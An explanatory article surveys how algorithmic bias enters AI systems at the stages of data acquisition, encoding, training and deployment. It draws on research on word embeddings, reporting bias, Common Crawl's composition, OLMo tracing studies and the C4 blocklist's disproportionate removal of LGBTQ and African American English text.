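# How algorithmic bias enters AI systems: acquiring data, encoding definitions, training and refining, and deployment

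## What does it mean for bias to enter an AI system, and at which stages can it do so?

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically treats or portrays groups of people differently in a way that people judge unfair. Researchers have found it in software that screens job applicants, recognises faces, transcribes speech, translates, and predicts which defendants will reoffend. The subject dates back to the 1970s but became widely known in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported that a risk score used in American courts was more likely to wrongly mark Black defendants than white defendants as high-risk.

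Bias can enter an AI system through human choices at four stages. In acquisition, developers choose, collect and filter data. In encoding, they turn ideas such as "toxic", "qualified" or "in need" into rules, categories, labels and target measures. In operationalisation, they train and refine a model until it works. In deployment, people and institutions put the system to use. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, found the usual explanation, that the data are biased, too coarse. It treats data as a fixed object, separate from the human choices that produced it, and leaves out what developers and users do afterwards.

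### Bias, prejudice and harm

"Bias" has a moral sense and a statistical one, and a single paper may use both. The standard moral definition comes from *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), the report of a workshop for designers. It counts a technology as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. A speech recogniser that mishears all speakers at the same rate isn't biased in this sense, because its errors are systematic but treat no one unfairly. Nor is a freak crash that loses one applicant's file, which is unfair to that applicant but not systematic.

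In the statistical sense, bias is not a fault in itself. *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (Hovy and Prabhumoye, 2021) describes a bias as a prior, an expectation held before seeing further evidence. A program that takes "bank" to mean a financial institution until the sentence mentions a river has this kind of bias, and works better because of it. Such a bias becomes a problem when it persists despite contrary evidence, or when somebody applies it to cases it was never meant for.

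In *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) tried to connect the two senses of bias with a pair of formulas. Let *Y* be the true value of whatever a model predicts, *Ŷ* its prediction, and *A* a human attribute such as age or gender. An outcome disparity exists when the distribution of predictions given the attribute, *Q*(*Ŷ* | *A*), differs from an ideal distribution, *P*(*Y* | *A*). Captioning software has this fault if it places women beside ovens too often. An error disparity exists when the size of the error, |*Y* − *Ŷ*|, is distributed differently for different values of *A*, as when a grammar tool makes more mistakes on text by younger writers.

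The first formula depends on an "ideal" that no statistic can supply. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a system should use male pronouns for computer scientists as often as men now hold such jobs, or half the time. Shah and colleagues leave that decision to the researcher, admit that agreement may be hard to reach, and suggest agreeing at least on a direction of improvement. Choosing what to compare the system against therefore still requires a moral judgement. They also insist that bias is a property of a model together with its application, so the same model can be biased for one population of users and unbiased for another.

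Prejudice is a hostile or demeaning attitude or association attached to a social group. People can hold it and systems can reproduce it, but it is narrower than bias, and much bias involves no prejudice. Friedman and colleagues describe a mechanical voting machine that displayed the ballot well above eye level for shorter voters, who tend to be women, especially elderly women. Designers could build such a machine without any prejudice against short people.

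Suresh and Guttag adopt a distinction between two kinds of harm from Solon Barocas and colleagues. Allocative harm is when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job, and representational harm is when it stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. Allocative harm gets more attention because it is easier to count, but language systems do a good deal of representational harm. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Hovy and Prabhumoye give the example of a translation tool that renders a sentence about a doctor and a nurse as "He is a doctor, she is a nurse." That translation is a representational harm, but the same association in a program that ranks job applications could deny someone an interview.

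### How a language system is made

In the first stage, acquisition, developers of a large language model gather text from web pages, books, computer code and other collections, then remove duplicates and filter the documents using rules or classifiers. The remaining text is the corpus, from which the model will learn.

Pretraining comes next, as part of the operationalisation stage. A program cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that followed, its penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the corpus. Nobody has to label the text,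 since the next token serves as the answer. Hovy and Prabhumoye see a central difficulty in this objective, which rewards a model for describing the world as the text presents it and includes no term for how anyone would like the world to be.

Post-training turns a pretrained model, which continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train it on example answers written by people or by other models. Annotators, who are often paid, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one according to written guidelines. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers, and they adjust the language model until its answers score higher. For mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer directly. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, test them on benchmarks, and keep the ones that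 do best, which is also a form of operationalisation.

Deployment begins when a company builds the model into a product, adds standing instructions and connects it to other software. A student might then ask it for help with an essay, or an employer might use it to rank hundreds of job applications. Some of what it writes ends up on the web or in the company's records and becomes training data for a later model, which is one form of feedback loop.

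Encoding can happen at more than one point in this sequence. Someone has to decide what counts as toxic before a toxicity filter can run, and that decision is recorded in a list of words or in the labelled examples used to train a classifier. Someone also has to write down what makes an answer better before annotators can compare two of them. Both decisions are encoding, although the first comes before pretraining and the second after it. Running the filter is acquisition, and training on the comparisons is operationalisation. The stages come in a clearer order in single-purpose classifiers, an older and simpler kind of language system: developers collect posts, annotators label each one abusive or harmless, a model trains on the labels, and a website uses the model.

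The name of the third stage, operationalisation, can mislead. Social scientists operationalise a concept by choosing a measure for it, and Suresh and Guttag use the word this way when they describe credit scores as a means of operationalising "creditworthiness". Choosing a measure belongs to the encoding stage. The operationalisation stage takes its name from the engineering sense of the word, which is making something operational. For example, a bank is encoding when it picks the credit score as its target, and the team that then fits a model to predict the score is operationalising.

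### Early accounts: Weizenbaum, Friedman and Nissenbaum

The idea that a program carries its maker's assumptions predates large-scale machine learning. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) called the programmer "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver". A playwright has to rely on actors and an emperor on troops, but a program carries out its script exactly. That passage is about what such power does to programmers, not about any particular social group. Elsewhere in the book, he argued that a program enforces one way of solving a problem, based on the programmer's picture of how the world works, and that its data also reflect human decisions because somebody selected them. He thus located bias in both data and code, and he also warned about users who trust results they do not understand.

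Twenty years later, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined computer systems then in use and sorted the biases they found into preexisting, technical and emergent. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that are usually older than the software. Its source can be society at large or one influential designer, and it can enter a system despite everyone's best intentions. One of their cases was a program that automated decisions under the British Nationality Act of 1981. The Act recognized a woman as the mother of all her children but a man as the father only of his legitimate children, and the program reproduced this bias by applying the Act faithfully.

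Technical bias arises when designers resolve technical issues, such as the limits of a screen, a flawed random-number generator or the need to put numbers on something qualitative. Friedman and colleagues cite punch-card voting systems, whose layout and long written directions made less educated voters more likely to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias appears only once real people use the system, typically some time after the design is finished, because the users, their values or the state of knowledge have changed. For example, American educational software that rewards competitive play can disadvantage pupils from a more cooperative culture. An inspector could in principle find preexisting or technical bias on the day of release, but not emergent bias, because it would not exist yet.

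These categories classify bias by its cause, not by the stage at which it enters. A preexisting attitude can enter through the text that developers collect, the definitions they write or the annotators they hire, so identifying the stage required a more detailed account of the work.

### The chain from population to decision

Suresh and Guttag represent the machine learning process as a series of functions, each of which takes the output of an earlier one. They identify seven sources of harm in this process and call each one a "bias", using the word to mean a cause of harm. Their running example, a lender's model for approving loans, makes the notation easier to follow.

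Let *X* stand for the things about applicants that matter, such as their financial circumstances, and *Y* for what the lender really wants to know, their creditworthiness. A sampling function *s* selects the *n* people in the dataset from a target population of size *N*. A measuring function *r* turns *X* into recorded features *X′*, such as income and number of credit cards, and another, *t*, turns *Y* into a recorded label *Y′*, such as whether the person repaid an earlier loan. Training on the sample produces a function *f* from *X′* to *Y′*, though it would ideally produce one from *X* to *Y*. An evaluation function *k* then computes a score for *f* on test data, which may come from a different process. Finally, a function *h*, often carried out by a loan officer looking at a screen, takes the learned function, a new applicant *x* and the surrounding circumstances *z*, and yields a decision,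 *d* = *h*(*f*, *x*, *z*).

Historical bias exists before the chain starts. It lies in *X* and *Y* themselves, in the world as it is or was, so even perfect sampling and measurement will reproduce it. For example, software that learns word meanings from news text will link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men because those associations are in the text.

A fault in *s* is representation bias. The developers may have chosen the wrong population, as when a model built on people in Boston is used in Indianapolis. They may have chosen the right population but have too few examples of a minority within it. If pregnant people make up 5 percent of a medical dataset, for example, the model has little data about them to learn from. The sampling may also be uneven. About 45 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, 2.1 percent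 from India and 1 percent from China. Classifiers trained on it were markedly worse at recognising a bridegroom when the photograph came from India or Pakistan.

A flaw in *r* or *t* causes measurement bias. The recorded quantity is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one wants to know, and it is less accurate for some groups than for others. If a factory monitors one site more strictly than another, it will record more errors there even if the work is equally good at both.

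Two of the seven sources concern *f*. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. Researchers who studied the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago hired members of the community to interpret them, and learned that some phrases that look like threats elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. A general model of Twitter would have misclassified them. Learning bias comes from the training method. For instance, compressing a model to save space can widen the gap in its performance between common and rare cases, because a model with limited capacity retains the most frequent patterns.

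Evaluation bias is a fault in *k* or in the data it works on. Images of dark-skinned women made up 7.4 percent of one common benchmark for face analysis and 4.4 percent of another. A program could fail on all of those images in the second benchmark and still score 95.6 percent if it got the rest right. Developers who compared products by that score would have had little reason to notice the failure.

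Deployment bias is a fault in *h*, a mismatch between the problem a model was built to solve and how people use it. For example, some scores were meant to predict a defendant's likelihood of future crime, but courts have used them to help set the length of sentences. A model can do harm in this way even if it performs very well in testing.

### Why more data repaired one model and not the other

Suresh and Guttag use two hypothetical cases to show why this is useful. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks, but it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records include too few women with heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. In the second, her co-worker is building a model to select laboratory technicians from their résumés, using human assessors' ratings as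 labels. The model recommends far fewer women than men. He tries the same remedy and collects many more examples of women, but the model's recommendations don't change.

In the medical case the fault was in *s*, because the labels were sound but there were too few of them for women. In the hiring case the fault was in *t*, because the assessors' ratings were a poor measure of women's suitability, and the same assessors rated every new example.

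Suppose the assessors give men of suitability *q* an average rating of *q*, but give equally suitable women an average of *q* − *b*, where *b* is the amount by which they mark women down. Suppose also that something in the résumé lets the model distinguish the men from the women. As the number of examples grows, the model's estimate for a woman approaches the average rating of women like her, which is *q* − *b*. More data reduce the random error around that figure but leave *b* unchanged, so they may only make the developer more confident in the same mistake. Changing *t* might help, whether through other assessors, a better procedure, or a different measure of who turns out to be a good technician.

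The medical half of Suresh and Guttag's story works because they stipulate that the labels are right, but the labels in real records might be wrong. They note that a recorded diagnosis is only a proxy for having a condition, and that medicine has a history of gender disparities in diagnoses that involve assessing pain. If doctors had missed some of the women's heart attacks, those patients would appear in the records as healthy, and a model trained on more such records would learn to miss them too. Collecting more data fixes a fault in *s* only if *r* and *t* are acceptable, and somebody has to check that they are.

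Historical bias needs a different remedy. More data from the same world will not remove it, but a developer can deliberately over- or under-sample so that the dataset's proportions differ from the world's. This adjusts *s* to counter a fault that *s* did not cause. Developers can sometimes best counter a bias at a different stage from the one where it starts.

### Sources of bias in language technology

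Suresh and Guttag's chain covers machine learning in general. Hovy and Prabhumoye listed the sources of bias in language technology. Their list builds on the four origins that Shah and colleagues proposed and adds a fifth, research design.

The first source of bias is the data. Many tools for analysing grammar were trained on newspaper text from the 1980s and 1990s, written mostly by educated, middle-aged white men. These tools identify nouns and verbs less accurately in the writing of people under 35 and of speakers of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans. The next source is annotation. Annotators may be careless, or may mistake banter for abuse because they don't know the norms of the people whose words they label. Well-informed annotators can also disagree for good reasons. For example, one linguist will call "social" in "social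 media" an adjective, and another will call it part of a compound noun.

The third source is the representation of the input. A language system stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, derived from the contexts in which the word appears, and prejudices in those contexts carry over into the embedding. The fourth source is the model, which may learn accidental patterns in its training data and exaggerate them. It also usually gives an answer even when it has no basis for one, as with the Turkish pronouns.

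The fifth, research design, covers what researchers choose to study. Most of them work on English, largely because tools and data for it already exist, and their work then adds more. A random sample of tweets from 2013 contained 31 languages. About two-thirds of them had no treebank (a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up), though many of those languages had millions of speakers.

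The table places the four accounts on the four stages.

| Account | Acquisition | Encoding | Operationalisation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum | selection of data | programmer's assumptions in code | | misplaced trust in results |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | preexisting | preexisting, technical | technical | emergent |
| Suresh and Guttag | historical, representation | measurement | aggregation, learning, evaluation | deployment |
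| Hovy and Prabhumoye | data, research design | annotation | input representations, models | |

Several of these placements are judgement calls, and whether bias can be assigned to a stage at all is disputed. Evaluation is under operationalisation because developers use test scores to decide which version of a model to keep, but someone also had to collect and label the test. Research design could go in any column. Embeddings are learned during training, but the associations in them come from the corpus. Neither of the two lists from 2021 has an entry for post-training, because training on human preferences was not yet the normal way to make an assistant. Its parts fit the existing columns well enough, with the annotators' guidelines and choices under encoding and the adjustment of the model under operationalisation.

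A source's place in the table also doesn't indicate how large its effect is. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review of research on medical AI, grouped the mechanisms reported in studies under five similar headings and calculated each heading's share. Those shares measure how often studies reported each kind of mechanism, so a source that is easy to study will have a large share regardless of how much it contributes to the harm.

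Historical bias fits this classification least well. It belongs under acquisition because it enters through collected text, but the people who collect the text may have made no mistake. Even a corpus that sampled everything people write, in exactly the right proportions, would contain it.

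## How does a model learn prejudice from ordinary text?

A language model learns prejudice the same way it learns grammar and geography, by predicting words. If people use different words when writing about one group than about another, the model learns those differences because they help it predict text. This can happen even if the training text contains no slurs or hostile opinions.

### Learning from co-occurrence

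Suppose that in some corpus "she" follows "The nurse said that" three-quarters of the time and "he" follows it the rest of the time. If a model gives "she" probability *p* and "he" probability 1 − *p*, its average penalty is −0.75 log *p* − 0.25 log(1 − *p*). The penalty is lowest at *p* = 0.75, the proportion in the text. With natural logarithms, it is 0.56 at *p* = 0.75 and 0.69 at *p* = 0.5, so training moves a model that gives both words equal probability towards favouring "she".

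A model represents words as embeddings, which are lists of numbers, because it can't store a separate figure for every possible sentence. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. "Nurse" and "midwife" both appear near "ward", "patient" and "she", so their embeddings are similar, and what the model learns from sentences about one affects its predictions about the other. The model's representation of each word therefore includes a link with women as well as with hospitals.

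Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how strongly two words attract each other:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) ) ]

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share of text windows (short stretches of a few words) that contain both words, while *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the shares that contain each word. If the words occurred independently, the ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. Each extra point means the pair occurs twice as often relative to chance.

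In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 windows, "nurse" occurs in 1,000, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 200,000. By chance alone, "nurse" would share 100 windows with "she" and 200 with "he", but it shares 300 with "she" and 100 with "he". Its PMI is therefore log₂ 3, about 1.58, with "she" and log₂ 0.5, or −1, with "he". None of the 300 windows has to express an opinion about women, because a factual sentence such as "She worked as a nurse in Leeds" also counts.

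Counting word pairs can also give the wrong answer. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more common in print than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times more common than "male quarterback". This is because writers tend to mention a person's sex when it is unexpected. A program that counted only these phrases would rate "nurse" as a more masculine word than "quarterback". Methods that compare all the contexts of a word are less prone to this error, and in the representations that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, "nurse" was closer to "female" than to "male".

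### Word embeddings

Those representations were early embeddings, which gave each word a single fixed list of numbers, or vector. Each vector is a point in a space of about 300 dimensions, and subtracting one from another gives a direction. The direction from "woman" to "man" is roughly parallel to the direction from "queen" to "king", so simple arithmetic can solve analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that an embedding trained on Google News completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

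They then wrote a program to find word pairs whose difference was nearly parallel to that between "she" and "he". Ten American crowdworkers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half the judges found 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen–king, and 29 stereotyped, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. These counts don't show how much of the vocabulary is stereotyped, because the program searched for pairs that differed by gender. The positions of occupations between "she" and "he" are better evidence. They correlated at 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was, and at 0.81 with the positions in a second embedding, made from web pages by another method. Professional journalists had written much of the news text, so abusive online writing can't fully explain the stereotypes.

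Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, compared an embedding with psychological tests of people. The Implicit Association Test times people as they sort words into paired categories, and treats faster sorting as a sign of a closer association. Their counterpart, the Word Embedding Association Test, replaces time with the angle between vectors. For a word *w* and two lists of attribute words, *A* and *B*, it computes

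*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

A positive score means that *w* is closer to *A*. The test then takes two equally long lists of target words, *X* and *Y*, and computes an effect size:

*d* = [ mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y* ] / standard deviation of *s* over *X* and *Y* together

With men's and women's first names as targets and career and family words as attributes, the embedding showed an effect of 1.81. An online test of 38,797 people had found the same association, with an effect of 0.72. For mathematics versus the arts, the effect was 1.06 in the embedding and 0.82 in people. For science versus the arts, it was 1.24 and 1.47, respectively.

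The first two numbers are on different scales, so they don't mean that the embedding was more than twice as biased as the people. The human figure reflects variation between people, while the embedding's reflects variation between words. The embedding's *d* also cannot exceed 2 when the word lists are of equal length. The finding is that the embedding's associations run in the same direction as people's.

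Some of these associations were prejudices in the strict sense. Names common among European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans were. Caliskan and colleagues linked this result to a well-known field experiment on which job candidates employers invite for interview. They also suggested that people may acquire some of their prejudices simply by absorbing the regularities of language.

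The prejudices a model learns also depend on when its text was written. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used embeddings built from books and other historical text for each decade of the twentieth century from 1910. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames in 1910 included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990, while "emotional" had become more strongly associated with women.

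Large language models have since replaced fixed embeddings. They compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, using the surrounding text, so "grandfather" the relative and "grandfather" the verb no longer share a vector. Researchers have also changed how they measure bias, partly because scores computed from a model's internal vectors may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real tasks, as Thaler, Köksal and colleagues noted in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024). Researchers now have models write text, then count what appears in it. In *StereoTales* (2026), for example, each prompt specifies one attribute of a character, such as religion, and asks for a short story. Three other language models then extract 19 attributes from the story. The researchers still measure co-occurrence, but they do so by recording which of these attributes appear together in the model's own writing.

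### How text differs from the world

A model can learn an unequal pattern from text that is accurate. Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly the embedding associated each of 50 occupation words with women, and compared this with the percentage of women in the job in American labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census records was 0.84. A program that screens applicants with such an embedding has accurate information about the labour market, but this adds no information about the individual applicant.

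Text is often inaccurate as well, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. Researchers call this reporting bias. News stories mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) takes this example from Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme's 2013 work. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears much more often than "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers are generally less likely to mention the colour of things that have one typical colour than of things that come in several.

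A learner that has only words can pick up these gaps. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about the colours of animals fit the incomplete information in what sighted people say. Scale helps somewhat. According to *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), the largest models of that time were starting to get typical colours right despite the skewed text. But that result concerns the colours of objects, which are easier to check than impressions of a religion or a nationality.

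Reporting bias often makes the newsworthy members of a social group stand for the whole group. Garg and colleagues trained embeddings on *The New York Times* from 1988 to 2005. Throughout that period, words for Islam were closer to words for terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the gap grew after the 1993 and 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center. A newspaper could report every attack accurately and still produce this association, because the uneventful lives of most Muslims aren't news.

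### Who writes the web

Third, text misleads because its writers are not a fair sample of humanity. Most developers of large models start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that the archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. The crawler also favours sites that many other sites link to. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) concluded that this makes the crawler less likely to reach the sites of digitally marginalised communities, and that the archive is not a representative sample of the web.

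*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares the languages of Common Crawl's pages with those of the world's speakers. The last column divides the first figure by the second.

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
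| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has by far the most pages, but German and Japanese have more per speaker. English has about thirteen times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. English has a slightly larger share of websites than of pages, at 49.5 percent in August 2026 according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*.

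Developers then skew the balance further when they choose and filter the text. Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens, was drawn partly from web pages, yet Thaler and colleagues report that less than 2 percent of it is in languages other than English.

Pages are harder to count by country, because anyone can register a .com address. In the crawls of early 2026, Common Crawl found 44.95 percent of pages under .com and .net. Country and regional addresses in Europe accounted for 29.70 percent, Asia for 8.89 percent, South America for 2.97 percent and Africa for 0.61 percent. The largest national shares were Russia's, at 4.56 percent, and Germany's, at 4.37 percent. North America's 1.59 percent is misleadingly low, since American organisations mostly use .com, .org, .edu and .gov. Some African sites use .com too, but probably not enough to explain such a low share for a continent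 with nearly a fifth of the world's people.

Who writes the training text affects which prejudices a model learns, as well as how well it handles a language. Caliskan and colleagues mention an implicit-association study in which Koreans and Japanese people, each living in their own country, found the other nationality less pleasant. A model might therefore learn a prejudice against Koreans from mostly Japanese text, or against Japanese people from mostly Korean text. A group that writes little of the text about itself will appear in the corpus largely as outsiders see it.

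### Tracing current models to their text

Researchers need access to a model's training text to link its behaviour to that text, but most companies keep theirs private. Researchers therefore rely on open models, especially the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI. Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women's share was generally lower than in American employment figures. When asked to continue neutral sentences about people at work, the pretrained OLMo model wrote about women and men in proportions that closely followed those in the corpus.

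Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested the co-occurrence account more directly and extended it beyond gender. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one term, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they used PMI to calculate how much more strongly the group was associated with the stereotyped term than with the alternative in a sample of the model's training corpus. They then checked whether the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. The two measures correlated positively in both model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training and appeared early in pretraining.

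A correlation can't prove that the counts caused the preferences, but Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models whose developers had varied the training text but kept the other settings the same. Leaving Reddit out of one corpus brought the gender scores closer to even on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The choice of text matters, but nobody could have predicted these results from Reddit's reputation.

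The evidence for commercial models is indirect. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that models from several companies produced similar patterns of race and gender when asked to invent workers in 41 occupations. Shared web text is a plausible cause, but the study did not examine training data.

Word counts in the training data do not explain some recent model behaviour. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked versions of OLMo 3 for stories about workers without stating their gender. In nearly all of 84 occupations, even the pretrained version made the workers female more often than they are in American employment figures. In the 15 occupations they studied in detail, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after a first round of post-training on example answers. Yet most of those 15 occupations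 appeared mainly with men in the example answers, and female words outnumbered male words overall by just 7.7 percent, which the researchers judged too little to account for the change.

This is the reverse of what Thaler and colleagues found in the earlier pretrained OLMo. The two studies used different models, corpora and prompts, so it is unclear which of these caused the reversal. Gadhia and colleagues traced only the post-training examples, so their study doesn't explain why the pretrained version favored women. Co-occurrence explains why a model has associations with groups at all, but it poorly predicts how many women will appear in a particular model's stories.

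### Is an accurate mirror biased?

If most nurses are women, it may seem odd to call a model biased for learning it. In their 2017 *Science* paper, Caliskan and colleagues described some of the associations as "simply veridical", in contrast to those about race, which they called problematic. The argument for letting models reflect such patterns is that a model exists to predict, and one that lacked information about who does which job would predict less well and be less useful, even to someone studying discrimination. Garg and colleagues could use embeddings as a historical record only because the embeddings preserved the attitudes of each decade. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) describes a more resigned version of this argument, that such biases are unavoidable, so there is little point in dwelling on them.

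One objection is that the Google News embedding reflects people's beliefs about jobs more closely than it reflects who does them. Garg and colleagues tried to predict how strongly the embedding associated an occupation with women, using both the real proportion of women in the job and crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically female it was. The ratings predicted the association well, and once they were included, the real proportion added nothing detectable.

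Current models also reflect society inaccurately. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four advanced models to write profiles of people, then measured two kinds of bias in the profiles. Stereotype bias is a consistent link between a group and a trait, and deviation bias is a gap between the mix of people in the profiles and in the real population. All four models showed both biases for several groups.

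The other objection would apply even if the model reflected the world accurately. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, where two students' directory pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. Because the embedding places computing words closer to male names, the search engine ranks John's page higher. There may well be more men in the field, but ranking Mary lower for that reason is unfair. The error is also systematic, because it would recur for every woman in the directory, so it meets the definition of bias given by Friedman and colleagues.

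The objectors have the stronger argument when a system makes decisions about individuals, but the defenders are right that a model should be able to report who works as a nurse. This fits Shah and colleagues' view that bias is a property of a model together with its application.

If a model keeps the gender associations it has learned, hiding names and pronouns would not be enough to stop an application from using them. In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67 percent of its similarity to "softball" to gender. A program that never saw an applicant's name could still associate her with receptionist work because she listed softball as a hobby.

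## What do the filters that clean a corpus take out?

Developers filter Common Crawl before training a model on it, because much of the archive is spam, menus, product lists and pornography. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran standard filters on a sample of the archive and measured how much text was left. Keeping only English left 28.2 percent. A widely used series of filters called RefinedWeb left 13 percent, and a stricter series, DCLM-Baseline, left 2.1 percent. When so little text is kept, a filter that removes a somewhat larger share of one group's writing can considerably reduce that group's share of the corpus.

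### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a word blocklist. A program deletes every document that contains a banned word, regardless of context, so a medical article is deleted if it contains the word "sex" once. Longer documents are more likely to be deleted. If each word has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being on the list, a document of *n* words remains in the corpus with probability (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for 500 words and 37 percent for 5,000.

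Language identification uses a small classifier to estimate, from words and letter sequences, how likely a document is to be in English. Developers remove documents that score below a threshold, which they have set at values from 0.5 to 0.99. The score usually covers the whole document, so a page that gives the same text in English and Chinese may be removed even if its English is faultless.

A toxicity classifier learns from online comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. It estimates the probability that each new sentence or document is toxic, and developers delete whatever scores above a threshold. Unlike a blocklist, it can account for combinations of words, but it also reproduces the labellers' habits, including a tendency to mark African American English (AAE) as toxic.

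Quality classifiers need examples of good text, typically Wikipedia articles, books, or web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up. Developers train a classifier to distinguish these examples from random web pages, then keep the pages that score well. The score measures how closely a page resembles the chosen sources, because nobody has judged whether any particular page is good. A variant uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia to compute each page's perplexity. This is the exponential of the average of −log *p* over the page's words, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each word. Developers drop the pages with high perplexity because they read least like Wikipedia.

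In a newer kind of filtering, a large language model rates a sample of pages, and developers train small classifiers to imitate its ratings. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi corpus of about 90 billion tokens made this way, with ratings for educational value and toxicity. Most developers also use simple rules to delete pages that are very short, repetitive, or missing common words such as "the" and "of".

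### The blocklist in C4

The founding study of what filters remove is *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). It examined C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google had used to train its T5 language model. C4 comes from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its makers' filters included a blocklist originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist and compared the two versions.

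The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or about 8 percent, but these contained 21 percent of the tokens. The deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as the surviving ones, as expected when a single word is enough to remove a page. To find their topics, the researchers grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

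The list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents containing "lesbian" or "gay", and classed 22 percent of the "lesbian" documents and 36 percent of the "gay" ones as non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was the kind of page the list was meant to catch.

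The researchers then compared removal rates by dialect. They could not know who had written each page, so they used a model that was trained on 60 million tweets and links vocabulary to the racial and ethnic make-up of the places where people tweeted. The model estimates the probability that a document is in African American English (AAE), Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or another variety, and the researchers assigned each document to the most probable one. The blocklist had removed 42 percent of the AAE documents and 32 percent of the Hispanic-aligned ones, compared with 6.2 percent of the White-aligned ones and 7.2 percent of the rest.

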